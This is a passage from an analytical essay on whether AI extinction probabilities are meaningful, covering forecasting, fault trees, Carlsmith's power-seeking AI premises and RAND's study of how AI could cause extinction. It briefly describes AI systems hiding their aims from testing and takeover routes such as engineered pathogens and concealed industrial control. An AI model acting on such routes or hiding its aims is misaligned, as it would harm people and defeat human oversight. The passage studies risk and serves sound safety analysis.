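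He also says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani criticise his use of 50% in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode replying to all five of his arguments. The Dutch book shows one problem with the 50% answer. Suppose a person knows nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, take permanent control without killing everyone, or do neither. If they gave each outcome 50%, they would pay £1.50 for three tickets, exactly one of which will pay £1, so they would be certain to lose 50p. They could give each outcome a third instead, but then the probability of extinction would depend on how many other outcomes they listed.

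This probably doesn't matter much for Alexander's main argument, since nobody is that ignorant. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability. But it shouldn't be too low, because AI seems more likely to destroy the world than a minor invention would be. Choosing a number within these limits takes judgement, and Alexander thinks people may as well state the number they choose.

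Alexander's argument from expert forecasters is weaker. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, might say that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached. Events it gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters would arrive at a similar figure, and an oil trader who used it would make more money than one who guessed. Alexander says that anyone who still won't call this a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. He then gives a 20% shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. But the reasons to treat the 17% as a probability are the team's record, the agreement with other forecasters and the figure's usefulness to traders. None of these reasons yet applies to Alexander's 20%, and calling it a shmrobability doesn't change that.

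### Changing a number and answering for it

In August 2024, Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament might produce different figures if someone repeated it. Hickman thinks forecasts should change, because the changes show how people interpret new evidence.

Her example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, one newspaper article said an attack probably wouldn't happen, another ruled it out, and President Biden called it a "distinct possibility". Readers would have found it hard to combine these into an overall judgement. Metaculus forecasters collectively gave an invasion a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Because the question closed within weeks and forecasters had plenty of evidence,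 the example is better evidence for the value of tracking a number than for the quality of a forecast for 2100.

People who state their probabilities can also find out where they disagree. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both say they would become more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%. Much of their disagreement is about whether such an attack will happen, which they could observe fairly soon.

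The sceptic's numbers are in fact incoherent. If the attack has a 1% chance, and the existential risk after an attack would be one in a thousand, then the risk by this route alone is:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

This is one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk the sceptic started with. Either the total should be higher or the sceptic shouldn't plan to react so strongly. The mistake is Hickman's, but it helps her case. Nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and a cyberattack would be worrying.

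Hickman also argues that dated probabilities make people accountable, because forecasters can't reinterpret them later as they could a phrase like "not urgent or serious". If someone has repeatedly underestimated AI progress, she thinks people should be slower to believe them when they say AI is all hype. How far a good record on AI progress carries over to extinction is a separate problem, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, themselves describe ordinary forecasting tournaments as badly suited to forecasting existential risk.

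### Comparing an event with several others

Tetlock thinks people give up too easily when an event looks unique. He would compare it with several overlapping reference classes, some broad and some narrow, as with Greece and the euro. Mellers and colleagues taught their forecasters to consider more than one reference class before looking at the details of the case, and to average their estimates when they had several.

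The first human heart transplant shows how an unprecedented event can be given a useful probability. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* reports that the surgeon gave the patient a 70% chance of survival. On a strict frequency view the figure meant nothing, because no surgeon had done the operation on a person before. But surgeons had transplanted hearts in dogs and kidneys in people, and had performed plenty of other heart surgery, and each of these provided evidence about a different part of the operation. The patient died after 18 days, which doesn't show whether 70% was too high.

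*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* records that Tetlock extends this approach even to the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. The approach is harder to apply to extinction from AI. The surgeon had comparisons for the main dangers, such as the new heart failing to beat or the body rejecting it. A forecaster of extinction from AI has comparisons for some steps, such as how quickly people adopt new technology, but not for the step where humans try to control something more intelligent than themselves. Tetlock gives a good reason to look for reference classes before calling an event unique, but forecasters of extinction from AI will still have to rely heavily on judgement.

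### Policies already contain guesses

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, doubts that their forecasts are highly reliable but gives two reasons for asking them about extinction. One, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, is that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. If that were true, the public could take some comfort from it. A survey can show that it is false, because the claim is about researchers' beliefs, not about what AI will do.

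This seems right, although it does little to justify the numbers. A survey could refute the claim with a yes-or-no question about whether researchers were worried. A percentage also gives some idea of how worried they are, provided they mean what they write.

Grace's other reason is that policymakers can't avoid guessing. Whether a government rushes a technology or regulates it, it is betting on the size of the benefits and harms. When no trustworthy model exists, she would prefer the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of whichever official decides. She doesn't want governments to act on the exact figures, and thinks the better response is often to analyse the problem more carefully and soon.

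Tetlock and colleagues make a similar argument against Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*. Taleb thinks forecasting tournaments are useless for rare and enormous disasters, and wants society to take precautions against such disasters instead. Tetlock and colleagues reply that precautions are expensive and nobody can take all of them. If people refuse to judge which disasters are more plausible, then anyone with a frightening enough story can veto a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Someone has to reject the far-fetched stories, which requires at least a rough estimate of their probability.

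They also ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Presumably the president would have prepared more. But they concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of forecasting methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

These arguments are weaker than Grace needs if the guess has to be a number. A government that pays for a safety programme shows that it thinks the risk is high enough to justify the cost, but it doesn't show whether it thinks the risk is 1% or 20%, and it may never have had to decide.

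### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

Some economists and philosophers think it is a mistake to express every kind of ignorance as a single number. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. A champagne maker knows roughly what proportion of bottles will burst, though not which ones, and can treat the loss as a regular cost. The same maker has no such proportion to use when deciding whether to enter an entirely new business.

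John Maynard Keynes held that a probability was a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and that it often had no numerical value. *The subjective theory* quotes Ramsey's reply that he couldn't perceive any such relations and suspected that other people couldn't either. In 1937 Keynes applied his view to the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, writing that there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability of these and that "we simply do not know".

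Keynes also admitted that people who have to act will behave as though they had calculated the probabilities. Ramsey's followers take this as a concession, because they think a person's behaviour shows what the person believes. Keynes meant that people who act this way are pretending to have done the calculation. Both descriptions fit a minister who has to decide about AI regulation this year. The difference matters mostly if someone later asks the minister to justify the decision with a probability.

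Imprecise probability is a compromise between the two, representing a person's belief by a range instead of a point. *Interpretations of Probability* notes that such a person's buying price may be lower than their selling price. Someone whose probability for AI extinction runs from 0.01% to 20% might pay up to 0.01p for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens, and demand at least 20p to sell one. They would decline to trade at any price in between, which makes them hard for a bookmaker to exploit, so they can avoid a Dutch book without pretending to have a single figure.

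Choosing a range also requires judgement. A person who can't justify 5% may have no better reason for ending the range at 20% than at 25%. Someone who starts with every probability between 0 and 100% has trouble learning from evidence. If the evidence multiplies the odds of extinction by ten, every probability in the range rises, but the new range still covers everything between 0 and 100%. To learn anything, the person has to rule out some probabilities before looking at the evidence.

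Alexander would rather keep the single number and let people ask about the evidence separately. The US intelligence community has tried to combine the two by having analysts attach low, medium or high confidence to their judgements. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who have both written with Mellers and Tetlock, argue that "confidence" can refer to how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, or how much the estimate could change as new information arrives.

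Alexander's fair coin and his coin of unknown bias both start with a 50% probability of heads, so someone betting on the first toss has no reason to prefer either. After ten heads in a row, the probability is still 50% for the fair coin, but for the other coin it has risen to 11/12, or about 92%, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely at first. Watching a few tosses before betting would therefore help a lot with the unknown coin but not with the fair one.

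Two estimates of 5% can justify different decisions. If a government expects good evidence about AI risk within two years, and waiting would do little harm, it has a reason to delay expensive measures and fund research now. If it expects the evidence to arrive only after the danger is beyond control, it has much less reason to wait. A p(doom) estimate alone doesn't show which of these situations the forecaster has in mind.

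### What a range can tell a decision-maker

Suppose a government's advisers put the chance of extinction from AI between 0.01% and 20%, and will not narrow the range. That may be enough for some decisions, even though the top of the range is 2,000 times the bottom.

Take a research programme that costs £10 billion and would reduce the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is. With 8.3 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is:

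- at 0.01%: 8.3 billion × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 83,000
- at 20%: 8.3 billion × 0.2 × 0.1 = 166 million

The cost per life is about £120,000 at the low end and £60 at the high end. If the government will pay up to £2 million to save a life, it should fund the programme either way. The advisers don't have to agree on a figure, but they do have to agree that the programme would work, which may be just as hard to estimate.

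Now suppose the government is considering a restriction on AI that would also reduce the risk by a tenth, but would cost the economy £10 trillion. The cost per life saved is about £120 million at the low end of the range and £60,000 at the high end. The restriction is worthwhile only if the risk is above roughly 0.6%. That figure lies inside the range, so the government can't decide from the range alone.

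Taking the middle of the range won't help. Halfway between 0.01% and 20% is about 10%, which favours the restriction. But people often compare small probabilities by ratios, and by that measure the midpoint is about 0.45%, roughly 45 times the low end and a 45th of the high end, which counts against the restriction. Without more information, the government has no reason to prefer either midpoint as its estimate. It would also need to know whether the range comes from one adviser who can't choose between 0.01% and 20% or from two advisers who are each confident of one end, because two advisers might be able to settle some of their disagreement by comparing evidence.

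### Stating a probability and having grounds for it

Anyone can state a probability for AI extinction, check that it is consistent with their other beliefs, and revise it in response to events. Alexander and Hickman's argument depends on this claim, and they make a good case for it. Unlike critics such as Gold, Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the claim. They object that the evidence gives little reason to prefer the published figures to ones many times higher or lower, and most of the arguments for stating probabilities don't address that objection.

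Defenders don't always need a well-founded number. Grace can refute the claim that nobody is worried as long as researchers answer sincerely, and a cheap programme may be worth funding across the whole range of estimates. But someone who wants the £10 trillion restriction because the risk is 10% has to give a reason for thinking it isn't 0.1%, since both numbers are coherent.

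## The case for modelling how a catastrophe would happen

One way to defend an estimate of 10% against one of 0.1% is to divide the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Anyone who doubts the total can then ask which step is wrong. Heidy Khlaaf and Eric Xing both want something like this from people who warn about AI. Engineers have used this method for nuclear reactors since the 1970s, when they had to estimate the risk of accidents that had almost never happened.

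### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks about once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling fails after one break in 100, and when it does, the containment building lets radioactive gas escape one time in ten. Multiplying along this branch gives the frequency of a serious release:

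1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000,000 per year

A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the faults that could cause it. If two pumps both have to fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either a broken pump or an empty water tank would be enough, the analyst adds the two probabilities and subtracts the small chance that both happen. Engineers use fault trees to get the probabilities for the branches of an event tree. They can then estimate the chance of a serious release without ever having seen one, because pumps and valves break often enough for engineers to count the failures.

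In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which applied both kinds of tree to two American power plants. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's summary for the public compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from falling meteorites.

The commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, and that their error bounds were greatly understated. The problems included thin data and failures with a shared cause. If two pumps each fail one time in 100, independently of each other, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood,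 both fail together about one time in 1,000. An analyst who overlooked the flood would underestimate the chance that both fail by a factor of about ten, even with perfect records for each pump.

The reviewers still thought the trees were the best method available and wanted regulators to use them more. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 supported both views. A valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators and three cores melted. The plant's designers had not allowed for a shared cause on that scale.

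So the trees were good at showing where a reactor was weak but much less good at producing a reliable total, even though reactor parts had failure records. An analyst of AI catastrophe lacks most records of that kind.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. Carlsmith sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

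| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
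| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for most of the figures. He puts the third premise at only 40% partly because he expects testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone uses them, although a system might hide its aims. He thinks the fourth could be false because smaller accidents would give people warning. And he doesn't think the fourth guarantees the fifth, since $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

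Other figures have less support. The 65% for the first premise comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't set out in the report, and he says he hasn't thought very much about the sixth premise. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that he has made six guesses instead of one.

The product is also very sensitive to the probabilities being multiplied. Lowering each by 15 percentage points reduces it to 0.8%, while raising each by 15 points, with the last capped at 99%, increases it to 18%, more than twenty times the lower figure. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show the fourth premise deserves 65% rather than 50%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

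In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled would get about the same answer, because his probabilities for the other four multiply to 9.9%. But he did not say which of his figures had changed, so readers can't tell, any more than they could from a poll, whether he had become more pessimistic about controlling AI or merely expected it sooner.

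### What multiplication does to an estimate

Splitting an event into enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, quoted in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, notes that five stages with a 90% probability each have a combined probability of 59%, and five at 80% have a combined probability of about 33%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI extinction for two decades, calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy.

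His side's favourite example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that after Trump had got through four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Trump's success in the early stages was evidence that he was more popular than Silver had thought, so it should have raised the probabilities for the later ones.

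The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of two steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance on its own, and a careless forecaster would multiply them to get 25%. But the chance of both is:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%

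Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, and the second step has an 82% chance. Carlsmith does ask for each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, but it is hard to imagine such a world vividly enough to revise all one's other beliefs about it.

He tried to check for this by compressing the argument into three premises, and again got about 5%. He says the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* provides better evidence. It reports the results from 2023, when the forecasting company Good Judgment put his premises to superforecasters. They gave an overall probability of 1%, but their median answers to the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. Some of that gap may arise because a product of medians needn't equal the median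 of the forecasters' individual products, but a fivefold difference between two ways of asking the same people is still large.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that people also make the opposite error. They hear a vivid story and forget how many things have to happen for it to come true. Asking for a single number doesn't avoid this, as Carlsmith also notes, because the estimate still depends on those steps even when they are left unstated.

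A model can also underestimate the risk by leaving out routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's 5% excludes catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that does what they want, less capable systems that seek power anyway, and everything after 2070. He calls the estimate a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises. That addition is a guess about whatever he didn't think of, and a reactor analyst who hadn't thought of a tsunami would likewise have had to guess how much risk was missing.

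### The average risk and the typical risk

If nobody knows the right probability for a step, an analyst can try many values instead of one. The health economist Alex Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, his entry in a contest held by the charitable FTX Future Fund for essays that changed its estimates of AI risk. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises but assuming that advanced AI had already been invented. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI.

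Bates then used a spreadsheet to simulate 5,000 imaginary worlds. Each world's risk was the product of one respondent's randomly chosen answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on. Just over half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty had a risk of 50% or more.

A chain with two steps shows why. Suppose each step has a probability of either 90% or 10%, and nobody knows which.

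| First step | Second step | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

The average risk across the four worlds is 25%, but the typical risk is 9%, and three of the four are well below the average. A single low probability makes the whole chain unlikely, however high the others are, and adding more steps widens the gap between the average and typical risk.

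Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, a kind of average that gives much more weight to very low values. It is a poor estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who has to bet, or to work out how many lives a programme would save, needs the ordinary average, as does the forecaster graded by Metaculus's scoring rule. Bates says the ordinary average stays at perhaps 15% in his simulations. He accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and he cares more about the spread.

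The spread reflects disagreement among 42 volunteers, which may be a poor guide to how uncertain anyone should be. The spreadsheet also picked each answer separately, so it often combined one person's optimism with another's pessimism. If the steps depend on a common fact, such as how hard AI is to control, their probabilities should tend to be high or low together. Bates acknowledges that his method fails in that case and says fixing it would take a better statistician.

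His practical suggestion still holds despite these objections. If the risk is probably small but could be enormous, it may be worth spending a lot to find out which it is. He used the simulations to look for the step that best separates safe worlds from dangerous ones, and found that it was whether people could contain an AI that had already acquired some power.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

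Carlsmith's fifth premise is about humanity losing power, and he doesn't describe how anyone would die. In 2025, RAND, a research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied how AI might kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

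They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate:

- Nuclear weapons probably couldn't do it. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland, and burning the most fuel-rich places would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
- Disease could. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, if the AI could also reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
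- Ordinary carbon dioxide wouldn't make the planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would. That is less than the weight of plastic people make each year.

Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to get human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating once there were no people to maintain it. In a fault tree, these would be the inputs to an AND gate, but RAND didn't assign them probabilities. It concluded only that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. A forecaster can't turn that into a percentage, but the four requirements should make extinction by accident seem much less likely.

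Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, both sceptical of p(doom), later complained that RAND had been inconsistent. It ruled out nuclear extinction because there are too few warheads, but allowed that an AI could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet. They asked why such an AI couldn't also build more warheads. The reason may be that governments watch fissile material closely, while the greenhouse gases come from ordinary chemical plants. But how much an AI could manufacture in secret is then one of the main assumptions, and it should be the same in every scenario unless the analysts justify changing it.

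The Breakthrough Journal writers also think extinction is the wrong test. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable even if the warheads ran out before everyone died. They would rather study how people might misuse AI, because in their experience new risks usually resemble old ones. These arguments would be a reason to model more outcomes than RAND did, but they don't show that extinction, the rarer outcome, is impossible.

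Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that already ruled the world would not need secrecy or speed. It could order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons on a pretext. On this view, the difficult part is gaining control, and RAND's findings about warheads and isolated villages apply too late in the sequence to reduce the risk much. RAND's analysis is most relevant if the AI has to kill people to gain control. Carlsmith's order of events, in which humanity loses power first, is closer to the Observatory's.

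### Models with some measured inputs

Cybercrime is a better subject for this kind of modelling, because it happens every day and leaves records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that wants AI companies to manage risk as the nuclear and aviation industries do. For each kind of attack they estimated:

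annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divided the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and multiplied the probabilities of the stages, as Carlsmith does. They first estimated the damage without useful help from AI, then the damage with it.

AI systems' capabilities are the best-measured input. The researchers used two sets of hacking tasks, and the best published scores at the time were 55% on competition puzzles and 12.5% on real software flaws. The estimates without AI are based on incident reports, police and company data, and case studies, and an expert reviewed each model. These records are incomplete because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

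Nobody has measured how much more damage criminals do once an AI can solve a given puzzle, so the link between the two rests on opinion. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect over two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, so for the full set of scenarios the researchers had a language model play five experts, and one human checked its answers for implausible ones.

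In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often much lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans also made mistakes, such as one estimate that an input with AI would be a third of its level without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

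Murray and colleagues found that current AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing, which depends on deceiving people, a skill that neither set of tasks tests. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, which they attribute partly to the simulated experts giving ranges that were too narrow. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

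Their method does avoid one of Bates's problems. When they simulate an attack, they take all the estimates from a single expert before moving on to the next, so a pessimist's answers stay together. Their forecasts can also be corrected in a way that Carlsmith's can't, by comparing the predicted losses from ransomware with the losses in later years. An extinction model could use the same method, but without the baseline.

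### Finding the disagreement

A poll would have recorded only that Carlsmith said 5% and the superforecasters said 1%. Because they answered the same six questions, readers can see which ones they disagreed on.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' medians, multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems seeking power cause $1 trillion of damage | 14% | 10% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 5.4% | 0.5% |
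| This is an existential catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree about the first row. The superforecasters thought powerful AI more likely to arrive than Carlsmith did, and more likely to be hard to make safe, but they were more confident that people would prevent very costly failures. Their estimates first diverge widely at the fifth premise, where Carlsmith gave 40% and the superforecasters gave 5%. They also disagreed about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (95% for Carlsmith, 40% for the superforecasters), which Carlsmith considers more a question of ethics than of forecasting.

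The 14 respondents to Bates's survey who called themselves experts gave higher overall risks than the full group. Here too, almost all of the difference came from one question, whether an AI that had gained some power would go on to disempower everyone. The experts' average answer to it was 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents.

Two groups who know this can discuss whether people could stop an AI that had already done serious damage, instead of arguing about when powerful AI will arrive. They could ask how quickly governments would notice, or whether anyone could shut the systems down. Researchers can study some of these questions with experiments, at least on today's systems.

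Identifying where they disagree hasn't settled the disagreement so far. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reasons and says most of them did little to change his view, though he became somewhat less sure of it. He is unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions this distant. He gives the fifth premise 40% because he thinks a world with a trillion dollars of such damage would be in dire trouble but might still recover. Neither he nor the superforecasters had any record of such recoveries to draw on.

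## How to estimate the chance of something that has never happened

Surgeons, engineers and astronomers regularly estimate the chance of events that nobody has recorded. Most of their methods start from the fact that the event hasn't happened yet. How much they can learn from that depends on how many chances the event has had to happen.

### No events in many trials

The simplest method is the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n comparable trials, its chance in each trial is probably no higher than about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations caused no deaths or complications. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all survive can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3%.

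The rule estimates how large a risk could be before it would be surprising that the event had never happened. If the event has a chance p in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is above 30.

The result is an upper limit, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule gives a limit of 1.8%. That is twelve times the known risk from the old agent, although nothing suggests the new one is worse. Drug regulators also use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some look more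 common than they are.

Treating the limit as a cautious estimate can also backfire, because overestimating one risk can lead to underestimating the one people care about. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. If the test's false-positive rate was at the rule's limit, she had about a 2% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts and settled on a lower false-positive rate, which raised the estimate of her chance to about 5%.

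For AI, the rule's limit is too high to be useful. Counting the 80 or so years since the first electronic computers gives a limit of nearly 4% a year, or 31% over the next decade. Counting something else, such as releases of new models, doesn't help much, because the limit for a future as long as the record is always 95%. This is because the rule sets the limit at the level of risk that would leave a 5% chance of the event not happening over the whole record, and the same chance applies to a future of equal length. The limit is low only for a future much shorter than the record, such as a surgeon's next operation after hundreds without a death. A forecast to 2100 covers almost as many years as computers have existed.

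### Laplace's rule and the choice of a trial

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered an estimate instead of a limit. Under his rule of succession, an event that has never happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every probability from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. This assumption has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without. For the contrast agent, the rule gives 1/169, or about 0.6%.

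Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. He meant this figure for someone who knows only the count, and he went on to say that the odds are far better for anyone who understands why the sun rises. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, notes that people have ridiculed the figure ever since, usually without quoting that qualification.

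Laplace's rule can work well when the trials resemble each other. Space shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger broke up in January 1986. The rule would have given a risk of 1 in 26, or about 4%, for the next flight, while some NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Over the whole programme, two of the 135 flights ended in disaster, or 1.5%. That rate is within a factor of three of the rule's estimate but more than a thousand times higher than the managers' estimate.

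With AI, it is much less clear what to count. Here is the rule's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, with each year as a trial and the count running to 2026:

| Counting from | Years without the event | Chance next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first modern humans | 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
| The first electronic computers (about 1946) | 80 | 1.2% | 11% |
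| The start of AI research (1956) | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| The launch of ChatGPT (2022) | 4 | 17% | 67% |
| Capable AI agents (say, 2024) | 2 | 25% | 77% |

A reader could cite the second row to support a figure of about 10% per decade, or the first to support a lower one. The first row is a poor guide because nearly all of its 200,000 years had no AI. The second has a similar problem, because it starts in 1950, when computers couldn't have killed everyone. The last row counts only systems that might do serious harm, so it is the most relevant record as well as the shortest. Under Laplace's rule, narrowing the count to dangerous systems always raises the estimate, even if those systems have done nothing alarming.

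The length of a trial can also affect the estimate. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists studying a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After T years without the event, its chance in the next t years is t/(T + t), which gives 50% for the earthquake. The result still depends on when the count starts. For extinction from AI, the chance in the next decade would be 11% counting from the first computers and 83% counting from 2024.

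A more basic fault is that Laplace's rule assumes every probability was equally plausible to begin with. In 1946, it would have given the first computers an even chance of wiping out humanity within a year. Like Alexander's 50% for complete ignorance, the rule can also produce impossible totals. Given ten mutually exclusive ways for computers to end the world, it would assign each an 11% chance per decade, for a total of 110%.

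Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* starts from Laplace's rule to estimate when researchers will build artificial general intelligence. Given no success from 1956 to 2020, the rule put the chance by 2036 at 20%. But because it assumes an even chance of success in the first year, it also implied, implausibly, that the field's founders had a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years. Davidson replaced the even chance with a figure based on other ambitious research projects and transformative technologies. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 lowered the 20% to 4%. Davidson deliberately ignored evidence of how close researchers were, which most people in late 2026 would want to see first.

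When the same correction is applied to extinction, the record contributes little. If someone's estimate for the first year was 1 in N, then after n years without extinction it falls to 1 in N + n. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 in 1946 would now be at 1 in 1,080, and someone who started at 1 in a million would be at 1 in 1,000,080. Eighty years of survival have barely changed either estimate, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from their starting estimates.

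Doctors can choose a starting point with more confidence than AI forecasters when they know the risk of an older, similar drug. There is no earlier version of AI with a known extinction rate. To estimate the risk of a new contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues started with the old agent's risk of 0.15% and allowed for the new agent's risk to be several times higher or lower. After 167 patients had no reaction, they concluded that the risk to the next patient was 0.022%.

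### From small events to large ones

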